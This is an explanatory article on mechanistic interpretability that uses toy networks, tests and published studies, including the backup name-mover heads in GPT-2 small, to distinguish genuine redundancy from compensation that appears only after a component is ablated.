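# Genuine redundancy and ablation-triggered compensation in neural networks

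## How a network can keep working after a component is removed

Ablation is a standard experiment on neural networks. A researcher replaces the output of one component while a trained network runs, then checks how the answer changes. If the answer gets worse, the component presumably mattered. Often, though, the answer barely changes, even when other evidence suggests that the component contributes a great deal.

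A network may keep working after a component is removed for either of two reasons. In genuine redundancy, other components were already doing the same work on the normal input, each whether or not the others were present. In ablation-triggered compensation, another component takes on the work only because the removal changed the input it receives. In that case, the component that does the work in the unaltered network is called the primary, and the one that takes over is called the backup. Researchers use "self-repair" for any later change that offsets an ablation, whatever its mechanism.

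### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Most language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the description of transformers that ablation work usually uses. Each token starts out as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Every layer takes its input from the running total of vectors, called the residual stream, and adds its output to that total. The stream itself does no processing.

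Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. In "The Colosseum is in", a head working at the last word can bring over information from the position of "Colosseum". Each layer has several heads, which run in parallel, and their outputs add up. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, also called feedforward layers, work on one position at a time. They multiply the position's vector by a matrix, pass each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiply by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) count as a component anything that adds its output to the residual stream. This includes a whole attention layer, one head, an MLP layer or one neuron.

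After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix to get the logits. Since the stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out as follows:

logits = (all head outputs + all MLP outputs + token embedding) × unembedding matrix

Each component therefore contributes a share of each token's score. Multiplying the component's output by the matrix column for that token gives this share, a method called direct logit attribution. Real models also normalise the stream before the last step, dividing it by a measure of its overall size, so the shares add up exactly only if that divisor is held fixed. Researchers usually summarise the model's performance on a task by the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen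 wrong one. For the Colosseum, that could be the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris".

### What "removing" means

Ablation is modelled on the lesion study, in which a neuroscientist damages a region of the brain and, if some behaviour suffers, infers that the region was involved in producing it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a paper on the theory behind such experiments, draws the parallel explicitly. If the behaviour does not suffer, it does not follow that the damaged part was uninvolved, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) warn against that inference in *The Hydra Effect*.

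To remove a component, researchers replace its output with another value, because the rest of the network still needs an input. Zero ablation uses zeros, and mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different input. For example, while the model runs on "The Colosseum is in", a researcher can replace a head's output with the one it produced on "The Louvre is in". A run with nothing altered is called the clean run.

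The choice of replacement value matters because every later component receives it. Zero is convenient, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It can delete information that later components needed. It can also "spoof" them by inserting information that makes the model treat the input as a different one, or that conflicts with the rest of the stream and puts the model in a state that never occurred in training.

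Li and Janson tried to measure how much of the usual damage comes from spoofing. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that hurts the model least. They compared it with the ordinary methods on a task in which GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has to supply a name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. The best constant already removes all the component's information about the particular input, so they argue that the extra damage under the other methods comes entirely from spoofing. An ablation score can therefore depend as much on the inserted value as on the component.

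Optimal ablation estimates how well the model could perform without a component. That estimate includes the effect of anything a backup does after the removal, so it does not separate redundancy from compensation.

### Direct and total effect

McGrath and colleagues treat the network as a causal model, in which one can set any component to any value and recompute the rest. The total effect of an intervention is the full change in the output, with every later component free to respond. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its clean value. Writing Y for the output, Z for the component, z′ for the replacement, and M = m for all other components at their clean values:

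total effect = Y(Z set to z′) − Y(clean)

direct effect = Y(Z set to z′, M set to m) − Y(clean)

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of removing a component was smaller than the direct effect on most prompts and in most layers. One would expect the total effect to be larger, since a removal also deprives later components of input that they need. It was smaller because later components made up for part of the loss.

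Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose that removing a head lowers its direct contribution to the right answer by 1, but the logit falls by only 0.4. Then self-repair is −0.4 − (−1) = 0.6. This measure gives the size of the offset but doesn't identify the mechanism behind it.

When removing a component has little effect, another component may have been doing the same work already, or it may have started because of the removal. The difference matters because people who ablate components usually want to know how the intact model gets from a particular prompt to a particular answer. A full account of that answer has to include both components if they were redundant, but it has to leave out a backup that contributed nothing until the ablation. A researcher may mistakenly dismiss the primary component because its removal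 had little effect, or credit the backup with work it does only after an ablation. McGrath and colleagues raise a version of this problem, asking whether the responsible component is the layer that has the effect in the intact network or the circuits that compensate afterwards.

### Two networks with the same ablation table

Three small networks, R, C and S, make the difference precise. They were constructed rather than trained, and are useful only for showing which differences a given experiment can detect. Each has two components and takes a single number u as input. On the clean run u = 1, and removing a component means setting it to zero. Every component is also zero when u = 0, so a resample ablation from a run with u = 0 would give the same results.

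In network R (for redundancy), components a and b each pass on the input u unchanged, and the output is their sum capped at 1, or min(1, a + b).

In network C (for "compensation"), a = u, b = max(0, u − a), and the output is a + b. Component b depends on a and makes up the difference whenever a is less than u.

| Removed | Output of R | Output of C |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | min(1, 1 + 1) = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
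| a | min(1, 0 + 1) = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| b | min(1, 1 + 0) = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| a and b | 0 | 0 |

The two columns agree in every row, and two components allow no further rows, so no pattern of single and joint ablations can distinguish R from C. The joint ablation does show that a and b interact, because removing both causes a loss of 1, while the losses from removing each alone add up to 0. But this interaction is equally consistent with both components working and with one working while the other serves as a backup. Philosophers of causation call these cases overdetermination and preemption, respectively. Optimal ablation doesn't distinguish the networks either. If the inputs are u = 0 and u = 1, the best constant for a is zero and the loss is zero in both networks.

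Mean ablation of both components gives different outputs in R and C, but only because the experimenter puts b's average from unaltered runs into the network. Suppose that u = 0 and u = 1 are equally common. The average of a is then 0.5 in both R and C, while the average of b is 0.5 in R and 0 in C. Replacing both components by their averages therefore gives min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1 in R and 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 in C. This difference reflects what b normally does, which can be measured without ablating anything.

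The shared table causes trouble for automatic searches. Many methods for finding a circuit, meaning the subset of components that carries a behaviour, test a network's connections one at a time and discard any they can remove without harm. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a greedy search keeps only part of a redundant group, because one member is enough to preserve the output. Methods that estimate each effect from a gradient keep none of the group. In network R, a greedy search that tests a first will discard it, keep b because removing b would now harm the output, and report b as the circuit. That result is correct but incomplete. The same search on C also reports b as the whole circuit, even though b was silent on the clean run.

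Joint ablation can distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component, which nothing else in the list can do. If a component n that is always zero is added to network C, then b and n are both zero on the clean run, and removing either alone changes nothing. Once a is removed, removing b as well has an effect of 1, while removing n has no effect. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activity, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact network, so no score computed from those quantities can tell them apart. The practical difficulty is the number of combinations. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so researchers need some idea of which components to remove together.

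### Looking at the clean run

The simplest way to tell R from C is to check b on the clean run, where it is 1 in R and 0 in C. In a transformer, the corresponding number is b's direct logit attribution, which measures how much b adds directly to the logit of the right answer on the unaltered input. It leaves out any effect b has through later components, so a component can score near zero and still be essential. This matters less for components near the end of the network, which have little after them to act through.

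Logits have no ceiling, so the ceiling in R must come from something else. If two heads each add 5 to the logit difference and nothing else responds, removing one lowers the difference by 5. Redundancy like that in R can arise if a later component takes input from both heads and saturates, or it can arise from the choice of measure. With only two possible answers, a logit difference of 10 gives the right answer a probability of 99.995%, a difference of 5 gives 99.3%, and a difference of 0 gives 50%. Judged by probability, either head therefore seems to be enough on its own, even though each contributes half of the logit difference. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn about this saturation in probabilities and about the thresholds in measures such as accuracy, and they trust the logit difference most when measures disagree.

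Direct contributions to the logits add, so two heads that only write the same answer in parallel cannot create a gap between direct and total effect. If removing a component lowers the logit by less than the component's direct effect, something downstream must have changed, even if only the normalisation. In example R, removing component a has a direct effect of 0, because b alone keeps the output at its ceiling, and the total effect is also 0. In example C, the direct effect is a loss of 1 and the total effect is 0. Self-repair in Rushing and Nanda's sense is therefore 0 in R and 1 in C.

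### Freezing and restoring

The freezing test removes the primary while holding the suspected backup at its clean-run output, so the backup can't respond to the removal. In R, with a removed and b held at 1, the output is min(1, 0 + 1) = 1. In C, with a removed and b held at 0, it is 0. Network R therefore survives without any change in b, while network C survives only if b can change. If everything except the removed component is frozen, the loss that remains is the direct effect of the removal. Freezing one suspected backup at a time shows how much of the offset passes through it. Gong and colleagues applied the test to GPT-2 small, holding suspected backup heads at their intact outputs after removing the primaries, and the model's margin for the right answer fell sharply.

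Real components can fall between R and C, in which case freezing separates existing redundancy from compensation. Suppose network C is changed so that a = 0.7u and b = u − a. On the clean run, with u = 1, a gives 0.7 and b gives 0.3. If a is removed, b rises to 1, so the output stays at 1. If a is removed and b is frozen at its clean value, the output is 0.3. So 0.3 of b's output after the ablation was already there, and the other 0.7 is a response to the ablation.

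One objection to the freezing test follows from Li and Janson's point about spoofing. Removing a while b behaves as though a were still present puts the network in a state that no input would produce, and later components may respond badly to the mismatch. In a large network, this could cause some of the damage seen after freezing. The clean contribution of b doesn't have this problem, which is a reason to measure it as well as run the freezing test.

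In the restoring test, we run the network on an input without the relevant information, here u = 0, and insert the value that a single component had on the clean run. In R, restoring b gives min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so b alone is enough to restore the answer. In C, the clean value of b is 0, so inserting it leaves the output at 0. The inserted value must come from the clean run. In C, b has the value 1 after a is removed, and inserting that value would restore the answer and make b look like a redundant partner.

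Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain the asymmetry between removing and restoring components. If the output needs both A and B, removing either one breaks it, but restoring only one does nothing. If either A or B is enough, removing only one does nothing, but restoring either one recovers the output. So removal finds the members of an AND gate and misses those of an OR gate, and restoration does the reverse. Chen and colleagues derive the same result for whole circuits and propose running both kinds of test.

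Heimersheim and Nanda also suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, since either component is sufficient for the model to work. This is right for R. For C, it gives the right result for removals but the wrong result for restoration, because b's clean value is not sufficient for the network to work. The OR-gate picture is therefore adequate for predicting which removals the network will survive, but it does not distinguish R from C, which matters for a claim about a real input.

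### When the offset comes from a suppressor

Removing a component with a large direct effect can also cause a small loss without any backup. In network S, a = u, s = −0.6a, and the output is a + s. On the clean run, a contributes 1 and s subtracts 0.6, so the output is 0.4. Removing a also reduces s to zero, so the output falls to 0. The loss is only 0.4, although the direct effect of a is 1, because s no longer subtracts 0.6. This is released suppression. If s were −a, removing a would not change the output. McGrath and colleagues use this limiting case as one of the toy functions for their results.

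Freezing s at −0.6 while removing a gives an output of −0.6, which is 1 below the clean output, so the loss returns to its full size. The same pattern appears in C, and a partial backup can match the numbers in S exactly. In a network with a = u, b = 0.6(u − a) and output a + b, removing a lowers the output by 0.4, and removing a with b frozen lowers it by 1, just as in S. Rushing and Nanda's measure gives 0.6 for both networks. The freezing test therefore detects that something responded to the removal, but not whether a backup started or a suppressor stopped.

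The sign of a component's contribution before the ablation can distinguish new support from released suppression. The partial backup b contributes 0 before the ablation, and the suppressor s contributes −0.6. Removing each one by itself confirms the difference, since removing b changes nothing and removing s raises the output from 0.4 to 1. A component could also combine the two effects. If its contribution went from −0.2 before the ablation to +0.3 after it, 0.2 of the offset would be released suppression and 0.3 would be new support for the answer.

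There is evidence for suppressors of this sort in trained networks. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear information out of the residual stream by adding its negative. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that consistently lower performance, so that removing them improves it, and they regard the problem this creates for evaluating circuits as unsolved. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go furthest, arguing that apparent self-repair is generally the release of an opposition already present in the clean run. They correctly object that a single deletion cannot distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the change in its input. But a proportional response would not show that the component had been opposing anything. In network C, setting a to 0.5 makes b equal to 0.5,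 so b also responds linearly, but it opposes nothing on the clean run.

The table collects the results, with "partner" standing for b in R and C and for s in S.

| Test | R | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean output | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Output with a removed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output with the partner removed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's value on the clean run | +1 | 0 | −0.6 |
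| Output with a removed and the partner frozen | 1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Loss from removing a, partner free | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Loss from removing a, partner frozen | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output at u = 0 with the partner's clean value restored | 1 | 0 | −0.6 |

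## Components that contribute together on ordinary inputs

Network R was redundant because its output was capped. Researchers impose a similar cap on a language model when they record only which answer scores highest. If several components raise that answer's score on the clean run, each will look dispensable when removed alone, as long as the others keep that score the highest.

### Many heads behind one answer

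Vision-language models, which take a picture along with text, provide an example. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five such models everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. They asked either about the colour in the picture ("What color is this strawberry here?") or about the object's usual colour, which requires stored knowledge ("What color is a strawberry usually?"). The models often reported the picture's colour in both cases, and answered only 17.7% to 55.7% of the questions about usual colour correctly. For the experiments on the models' internals, Lietzow and colleagues kept only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, which left 212 of 467 for Qwen-VL 7B and 121 for PaliGemma 3B.

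They then looked for attention heads that determine which of the two colours the model answers with. They ran a model on the same picture with each question, copied one head's output at the last token from one run into the other, and measured how far the logit difference between the two colours moved. Most heads had almost no effect, but 21 in Qwen-VL 7B and 8 in PaliGemma 3B moved the answer towards that of the run their output was copied from. They then zero-ablated these heads at the last token, one at a time and all together.

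Removing all 21 heads from Qwen-VL 7B flipped 68.4% of its answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture. It flipped only 2.4% of the answers about the colour in the picture, so the heads matter mainly for stored knowledge. Removing any one head flipped at most 9.4% of the answers about the usual colour, and 85.5% of the examples that flipped when all the heads were removed did not flip when any one head was removed. The effect was more concentrated in PaliGemma 3B. Removing its 8 heads together flipped 95.9% of answers, and one head in layer 15 accounted for 60.3% of that effect. Only 35.3% of the flipped examples did not flip when any one head was removed.

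Lietzow and colleagues call an example "fully compensated" if its answer stayed the same whichever single head was removed. The term suggests that other heads responded to the removal, but counting flipped answers can't establish that. Suppose ten heads each add 0.3 to the margin by which the right answer leads, for a total of 3.0. Removing one leaves 2.7, so the answer stays the same even if the other nine heads contribute the same amount as before.

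In the colour task, the rest of the model favours the colour in the picture. Suppose this lowers the right answer's margin by 1.5. The right answer then leads by 1.5 with all ten heads and by 1.2 with nine, and trails by 1.5 with none. Someone who records only the winning answer will see no effect from removing any single head and a large effect from removing all ten, a result that a network with backups could also produce.

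Removing a single component lowered the right answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7, even when the drop was too small to change the answer, so any compensation was at most partial.

Lietzow and colleagues report no test for such a response, such as comparing direct with total effects, freezing the remaining heads, or measuring what those heads do after a removal. The 21 heads in Qwen-VL 7B lie in layers 17 to 26, so the later ones could respond to the loss of an earlier one. If the heads' effects simply add, the group's effect on the margin should equal the sum of the single-head effects, but the study gives the group's effect only as a percentage of flipped answers.

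The copying experiment shows that these heads differ from the components of network R, either of which was enough on its own. Copying one head's output from the "usually" run into the "here" run tests whether that head can restore the stored-knowledge answer, and it flipped the answer in at most 2.6% of cases. Lietzow and colleagues nevertheless describe the heads as sufficient for that answer, citing flip rates of 26.9% to 74.0%. Those rates come from copying in the opposite direction, which replaces a head's output in the "usually" run and so tests whether the head is necessary.

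Those rates are well above the 9.4% that the strongest head in Qwen-VL 7B reached under zero ablation. A head's output from the "here" run can push the model toward the picture's colour, so swapping it in can have a larger effect than setting the head to zero. There is good evidence that these heads contribute together on an ordinary input, but not that any of them duplicates another.

### Four routes to one fact

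Research on factual recall gives more direct evidence of shared work, because it measures what each component contributes when the model runs unaltered. Geva and colleagues (2023) described recall as a series of steps in which early layers gather facts about the subject at the subject's position, information about the question reaches the last position, and attention heads there pick out the requested fact. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) examined what individual components do at the last position, using 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They found four groups of components that each raise the answer's score, rather than a single mechanism that selects the answer.

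Chughtai and colleagues measured each component's contribution to the model's answer with an extended form of direct logit attribution. An attention head's output is a weighted sum of what it reads from each position, so for the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", they could split a head's contribution to "Italy" into a part from "The Colosseum" and a part from "is in the country of". They call a head a subject head if the first part is on average more than ten times the second, and a relation head if the second is more than ten times the first. The important heads in between are mixed heads, and the MLP layers make up the fourth group.

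Subject heads raise the logits of facts about the subject, whether or not they are relevant. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises the logit for "basketball". Relation heads raise the logits of many countries after "is in the country of", without favouring the right one. The MLP layers at the last position also raise the logits of many members of the relevant category. Mixed heads combine both effects. On "Mike Trout plays the sport of", for example, one head in layer 22 adds 0.52 to the logit for "baseball" from the name and 0.60 from the words after it. The right answer ends up with the highest logit because every group raises it.

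| Group | Share of the right answer's logit | Rise in loss without it, sports | Rise in loss without it, countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 18% | 17% | 250% |
| Relation heads | 24% | 254% | 710% |
| Mixed heads | 27% | 346% | 375% |
| MLP layers | 30% | 483% | 207% |

The shares in the table are averages over all prompts, measured relative to the mean logit of the vocabulary. They leave out several components that lower the right answer's score, so they show how the support for that answer is divided, not its net score. The loss rises as the model gives the right answer less probability.

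Chughtai and colleagues measured the increases in loss by cutting only the direct path from a group to the logits, so every other component still received the group's normal output. They chose this method because McGrath and colleagues had found that self-repair masks the effects of ordinary ablations in factual recall. Because cutting only the direct path didn't trigger any backup, the increases in loss measure what each group was already contributing on the clean run. They don't measure how much the loss would rise if the whole group were removed and later components could respond.

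Genuine redundancy also requires each component to contribute whether or not the others are present, and the evidence for this is less complete. Chughtai and colleagues took the outputs of the top five relation heads from a prompt about one athlete and inserted them into a prompt about another. On average, performance on the sports questions did not fall. This shows that the relation heads don't depend on who the subject is, but they could still depend on the subject heads.

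The separation was also weaker in a larger model, Pythia-6.9b. One of its relation heads raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while reading only from the words after the name. When the researchers stopped those words from attending to the name, the head raised the same sports for everyone. Evidently, some earlier component had copied information about the athlete to those words, and the relation head relied on it.

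Contributions can add without being redundant. Chughtai and colleagues give the example of a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed bias subtracts 1.5. On the clean run, the number 12 scores 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the answer is "true". Removing either circuit lowers the score to −0.5 and changes the answer to "false", so neither is redundant. The contributions of the ten heads in the earlier example also add, but the model can lose four of those heads and still give the right answer.

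Factual recall looks more like the divisibility example. Cutting any one group's direct path raised the loss for every relation the researchers tested, by between 11% and 714%. Their definition of an additive mechanism excludes duplicates, since it requires the components to have meaningfully different outputs. Their finding is better described as cooperation between components that all contribute on the normal input. An account of the clean run has to include all of them, as it would if they were redundant.

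### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In both studies, the researchers had to find the right group of components before they could remove it. Automatic searches usually test connections one at a time. Chen and colleagues work out what such searches can find by sorting connections into three kinds of gate. Each gate has one or more senders and a receiver, the component at the end of the connections. In an AND gate the receiver needs all its senders, in an OR gate any one of them is enough, and in an ADDER gate each sender contributes its own amount.

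Chen and colleagues built all three in a one-layer toy transformer with two attention heads. Each head outputs 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, except that the second head in the ADDER gate outputs 1.5. Here x is the sum of the two outputs:

| Gate | Formula | Both on | One on | Both off | Loss from removing one | Gain from restoring one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
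| OR | min(1, x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | x | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | 1 or 1.5 | 1 or 1.5 |

The last two columns give the results of the removing and restoring tests, which researchers who search for circuits call noising and denoising. Noising puts values from a corrupted prompt into a run on a clean prompt, one at a time, and denoising does the reverse. The clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the corrupted prompt might replace the second "John" with "Alice". Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as testing which activations were necessary and denoising as testing which were sufficient.

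Noising therefore misses OR gates and denoising misses AND gates, while both tests find ADDER gates. Chen and colleagues run a search of each kind and label a connection AND if only the noising search keeps it, OR if only the denoising search keeps it, and ADDER if both do. They also combine the two tests inside existing search methods to get a single complete circuit. A greedy search adds the damage from noising a connection to the damage from denoising it, then compares the total with a threshold. A gradient method adds two gradients, one from each run. For a method that learns a mask over the connections, they train one mask for each test and average the two.

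The sorting rule can mislabel connections. A greedy noising search keeps one sender of each OR gate, just as it would keep b in network R. The denoising search also keeps that sender, so the rule would label it ADDER. The labels also depend on how many connections each search may keep. If the noising list is much longer than the denoising list, some ADDER connections will appear only in the longer list and look like AND connections. The researchers therefore make the two lists equally long, which gave acceptable scores on their own measure of misalignment.

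They tested the method on GPT-2 small with three tasks involving names, dates and grammatical agreement. In one check on the name task, they removed either one or two connections to the same receiver and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted. For OR gates, removing one connection had little effect. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and considerably more for ADDER gates. These results match the definitions, but the rule had already selected connections that behaved roughly this way.

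Removing the whole circuit from the model is a stronger test of the circuit's completeness. If the search has missed one of two redundant connections, the model can still use the missed one. At equal sizes, from 100 to 5,000 connections, removing the combined circuit hurt the model more than removing the one found by noising alone. The gap was widest for the gradient method, which misses OR gates entirely under noising.

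Combined circuits also varied less across searches with 30 random seeds. For 1,000-connection circuits found with the mask method on the name task, pairs of noising circuits differed by about 90 more connections on average than pairs of combined circuits. One would expect this if noising picks an arbitrary member of each redundant group, but averaging two masks would probably reduce the variation somewhat even in a network without OR gates.

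When everything outside the circuit was corrupted, the combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour only about as well as the noising circuits did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to demonstrate an advantage over existing methods. The result doesn't really count against their account of redundancy, since one sender of an OR gate is enough to reproduce the behaviour. But for the same reason, the usual test of a circuit gives researchers little reason to look for the other senders.

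Chen and colleagues compared the gates with an earlier, hand-made description of the name circuit and found that nearly all the OR gates received connections from several heads with the same function. For example, several heads that detect a repeated name fed the same later head. AND gates mostly combined heads with different functions. The three main heads that write the answer fed into the final output through an ADDER gate, so their contributions summed there.

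ADDER gates had by far the largest effect on the output across the tasks. The greedy search found about as many OR connections as connections of the other two kinds, while the gradient and mask methods found far fewer OR connections. The results are therefore evidence that GPT-2 small contains OR gates, but they don't show how common those gates are.

These OR gates are evidence of existing redundancy rather than dormant backups, because the searches cut single connections instead of removing whole components. In network C, if a's connection to the output is cut, b still receives input from a, so b stays at zero and the network gives the wrong answer. Restoring b's clean value doesn't help, because that value is also zero. At least in this simple case, a dormant backup wouldn't appear as a sender in an OR gate.

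### How far removal and restoration disagree

Real components can be only partly sufficient or partly dispensable. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measure how far the two tests disagree about a given component. They compare the output Y, usually a logit difference, across four runs: the clean run, the corrupted run, and each of these with the component's value replaced by its value from the other run.

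noising effect = Y(clean) − Y(clean, with the component corrupted)

denoising effect = Y(corrupted, with the component clean) − Y(corrupted)

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

For a sender in the toy gates, the interaction is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for ADDER. The interaction is positive when the component has more effect while the rest of the network runs on the clean input, and negative when it has less.

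Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction can be no larger than the product of three quantities: how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, how far it moves everything else that reaches the same point in the residual stream, and how sharply the output of the later layers curves between the four states. The interaction is zero if the later layers just add the effects of the two changes, however large the changes are.

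The choice of corrupted prompt therefore affects which components look redundant. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads in GPT-2 small by their noising effects and again by their denoising effects. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted prompt was the clean one with the names swapped, but 0.509 when it contained three unrelated names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

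Both redundancy and compensation can cause a negative interaction. In both R and C, removing component a has no effect and restoring it recovers the answer, so its interaction is −1 in each. Compensation can also occur when the interaction is zero. A later component that responds in strict proportion to the change in its input reduces the noising and denoising effects by the same amount, so their difference stays at zero.

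Vaidyanathan and colleagues use joint ablation to find out which components interact. They take the loss from removing two components together and subtract the losses from removing each one alone. For two components feeding an OR gate, this gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, because each matters more once the other is gone. For an AND gate, it gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because removing the second component does no further harm. They found negative values for all 36 pairs they tested, each made up of a head that detects the repeated name and a later head that uses this information. Adding up the losses from single ablations along such a chain therefore counts some of the damage twice.

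The same comparison can be made for groups of heads. The circuit for the name task contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Removing those 26 lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The total drop was smaller because removing the other 118 heads after the circuit had been removed raised the logit difference by 1.08. Removing the same 118 heads from the intact model lowered it by 1.44. As a group, then, these heads help on an ordinary input but push towards the wrong name in the damaged model, so their behaviour after the ablation is a poor guide to what they do on the clean run.

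Restoring a single head and removing it can also give conflicting results. Head 9 in layer 9 is one of the name movers, the heads that copy the missing name to the output. Over 1,000 pairs of prompts, restoring it raised the logit difference by 2.575 on average, while removing it lowered the difference by only 0.294, so its interaction was −2.281. Someone who looked only at the removal would think the head hardly mattered.

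Four other heads behave much like the name movers and also have negative interactions. Three of them show almost no redundancy with the name movers. If they were redundant, removing them should do more damage once the name movers are gone, but the effect of the joint ablation differed from the sum of the separate effects by at most 0.02. Something else in the network must account for most of their negative interactions.

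The reverse happened with head 2 in layer 10. Removing it from the intact model lowered the logit difference by only 0.05, but removing it after the name movers were gone lowered the difference by 0.31. Its interaction was only −0.07, so a search for negative interactions would have missed it, even though it was the head whose contribution grew.

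## Name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) reported the first known case of self-repair in a language model, GPT-2 small, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. The logit difference, which in this example is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John", averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. The right name scored higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of them.

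One can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and giving the other. Wang and colleagues found a set of attention heads that does roughly this. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Four later heads carry this information to the last word, where it makes the name movers attend less to "John". The three name movers, L9H6 (head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero), L9H9 and L10H0, then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, also attend to "Mary", but they lower its score.

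To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated the output each head would produce if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

### Two routes to the same signal

Two groups of heads detect the repeated name. The duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. The induction heads attend to the word after the first "John". They can find that word because earlier heads have copied "John" to its position. Both attention patterns depend on the position of the first "John", and both groups pass on this position.

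Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing both groups' outputs with those from sentences that gave a different position signal. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as altering the four heads that carry the signal forward. Changing the names while keeping their positions had less than 8% of that effect.

The duplicate-token heads and the induction heads supply the same information on an ordinary sentence, but the circuit needed both when Wang and colleagues ran it with every other head ablated. In this series of tests, the circuit scored 2.62 intact, 0.60 without the duplicate-token heads, and 0.97 without the induction heads. If either group had been enough, the circuit would have kept most of its 2.62. The two groups therefore cooperate, like the two circuits in the divisibility example. These figures come from the isolated circuit, so they don't show whether other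 heads in the full model could make up for losing one group.

### The discovery of the backups

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same wording but three unrelated names. Averaging over the task's own sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats, because one does in every sentence.

Each type of head seemed to have several copies, so they removed all three name movers at once to check for others they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%, which surprised them. When they measured the direct effects of the remaining heads again, several heads with small effects in the intact model had become the main contributors. They excluded heads that already had another role in the circuit, kept the eight others whose effect exceeded 2%, and named them backup name movers. They describe this choice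 as arbitrary but report that the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's behavior. They guessed that the backups exist because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network.

The label "backup" is therefore based on what a head did after the knockout. In the intact model, four of the eight heads (L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10) attended to names and copied them much as the name movers do. L10H2 and L11H9 attended equally to both names and copied both, which has little effect on the logit difference. L11H2 favoured "John", the wrong answer, and L9H7 attended mainly to the second "John".

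The order of the layers rules out compensation by two of the eight backups. L9H0 and L9H7 run in parallel with the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 and before L10H0, so they receive the same input and write the same output whether or not the name movers are ablated. Only the later MLP layers and the normalisation can change the effect of that output. The four backups in layer 10 can respond to the loss of L9H6 and L9H9 but not of L10H0, which is in their own layer, and only the two in layer 11 can respond to the loss of all three.

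By the same argument, L9H6 and L9H9 are genuinely redundant with each other. Both copy the right name on an ordinary sentence, and neither can depend on the other because they run in parallel in the same layer. Removing one can still reduce the model's performance, since the name movers' contributions add up at the output.

Wang and colleagues had early evidence that the backups matter little on an ordinary sentence. A smaller circuit, without the backups or the negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46. The close match may understate the backups' role, because leaving out the negative heads raises the logit difference and could hide the loss of some support from the backups. When Wang and colleagues removed a whole class of heads from both the smaller circuit and the model, the model often did much better, since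 it still had its backups.

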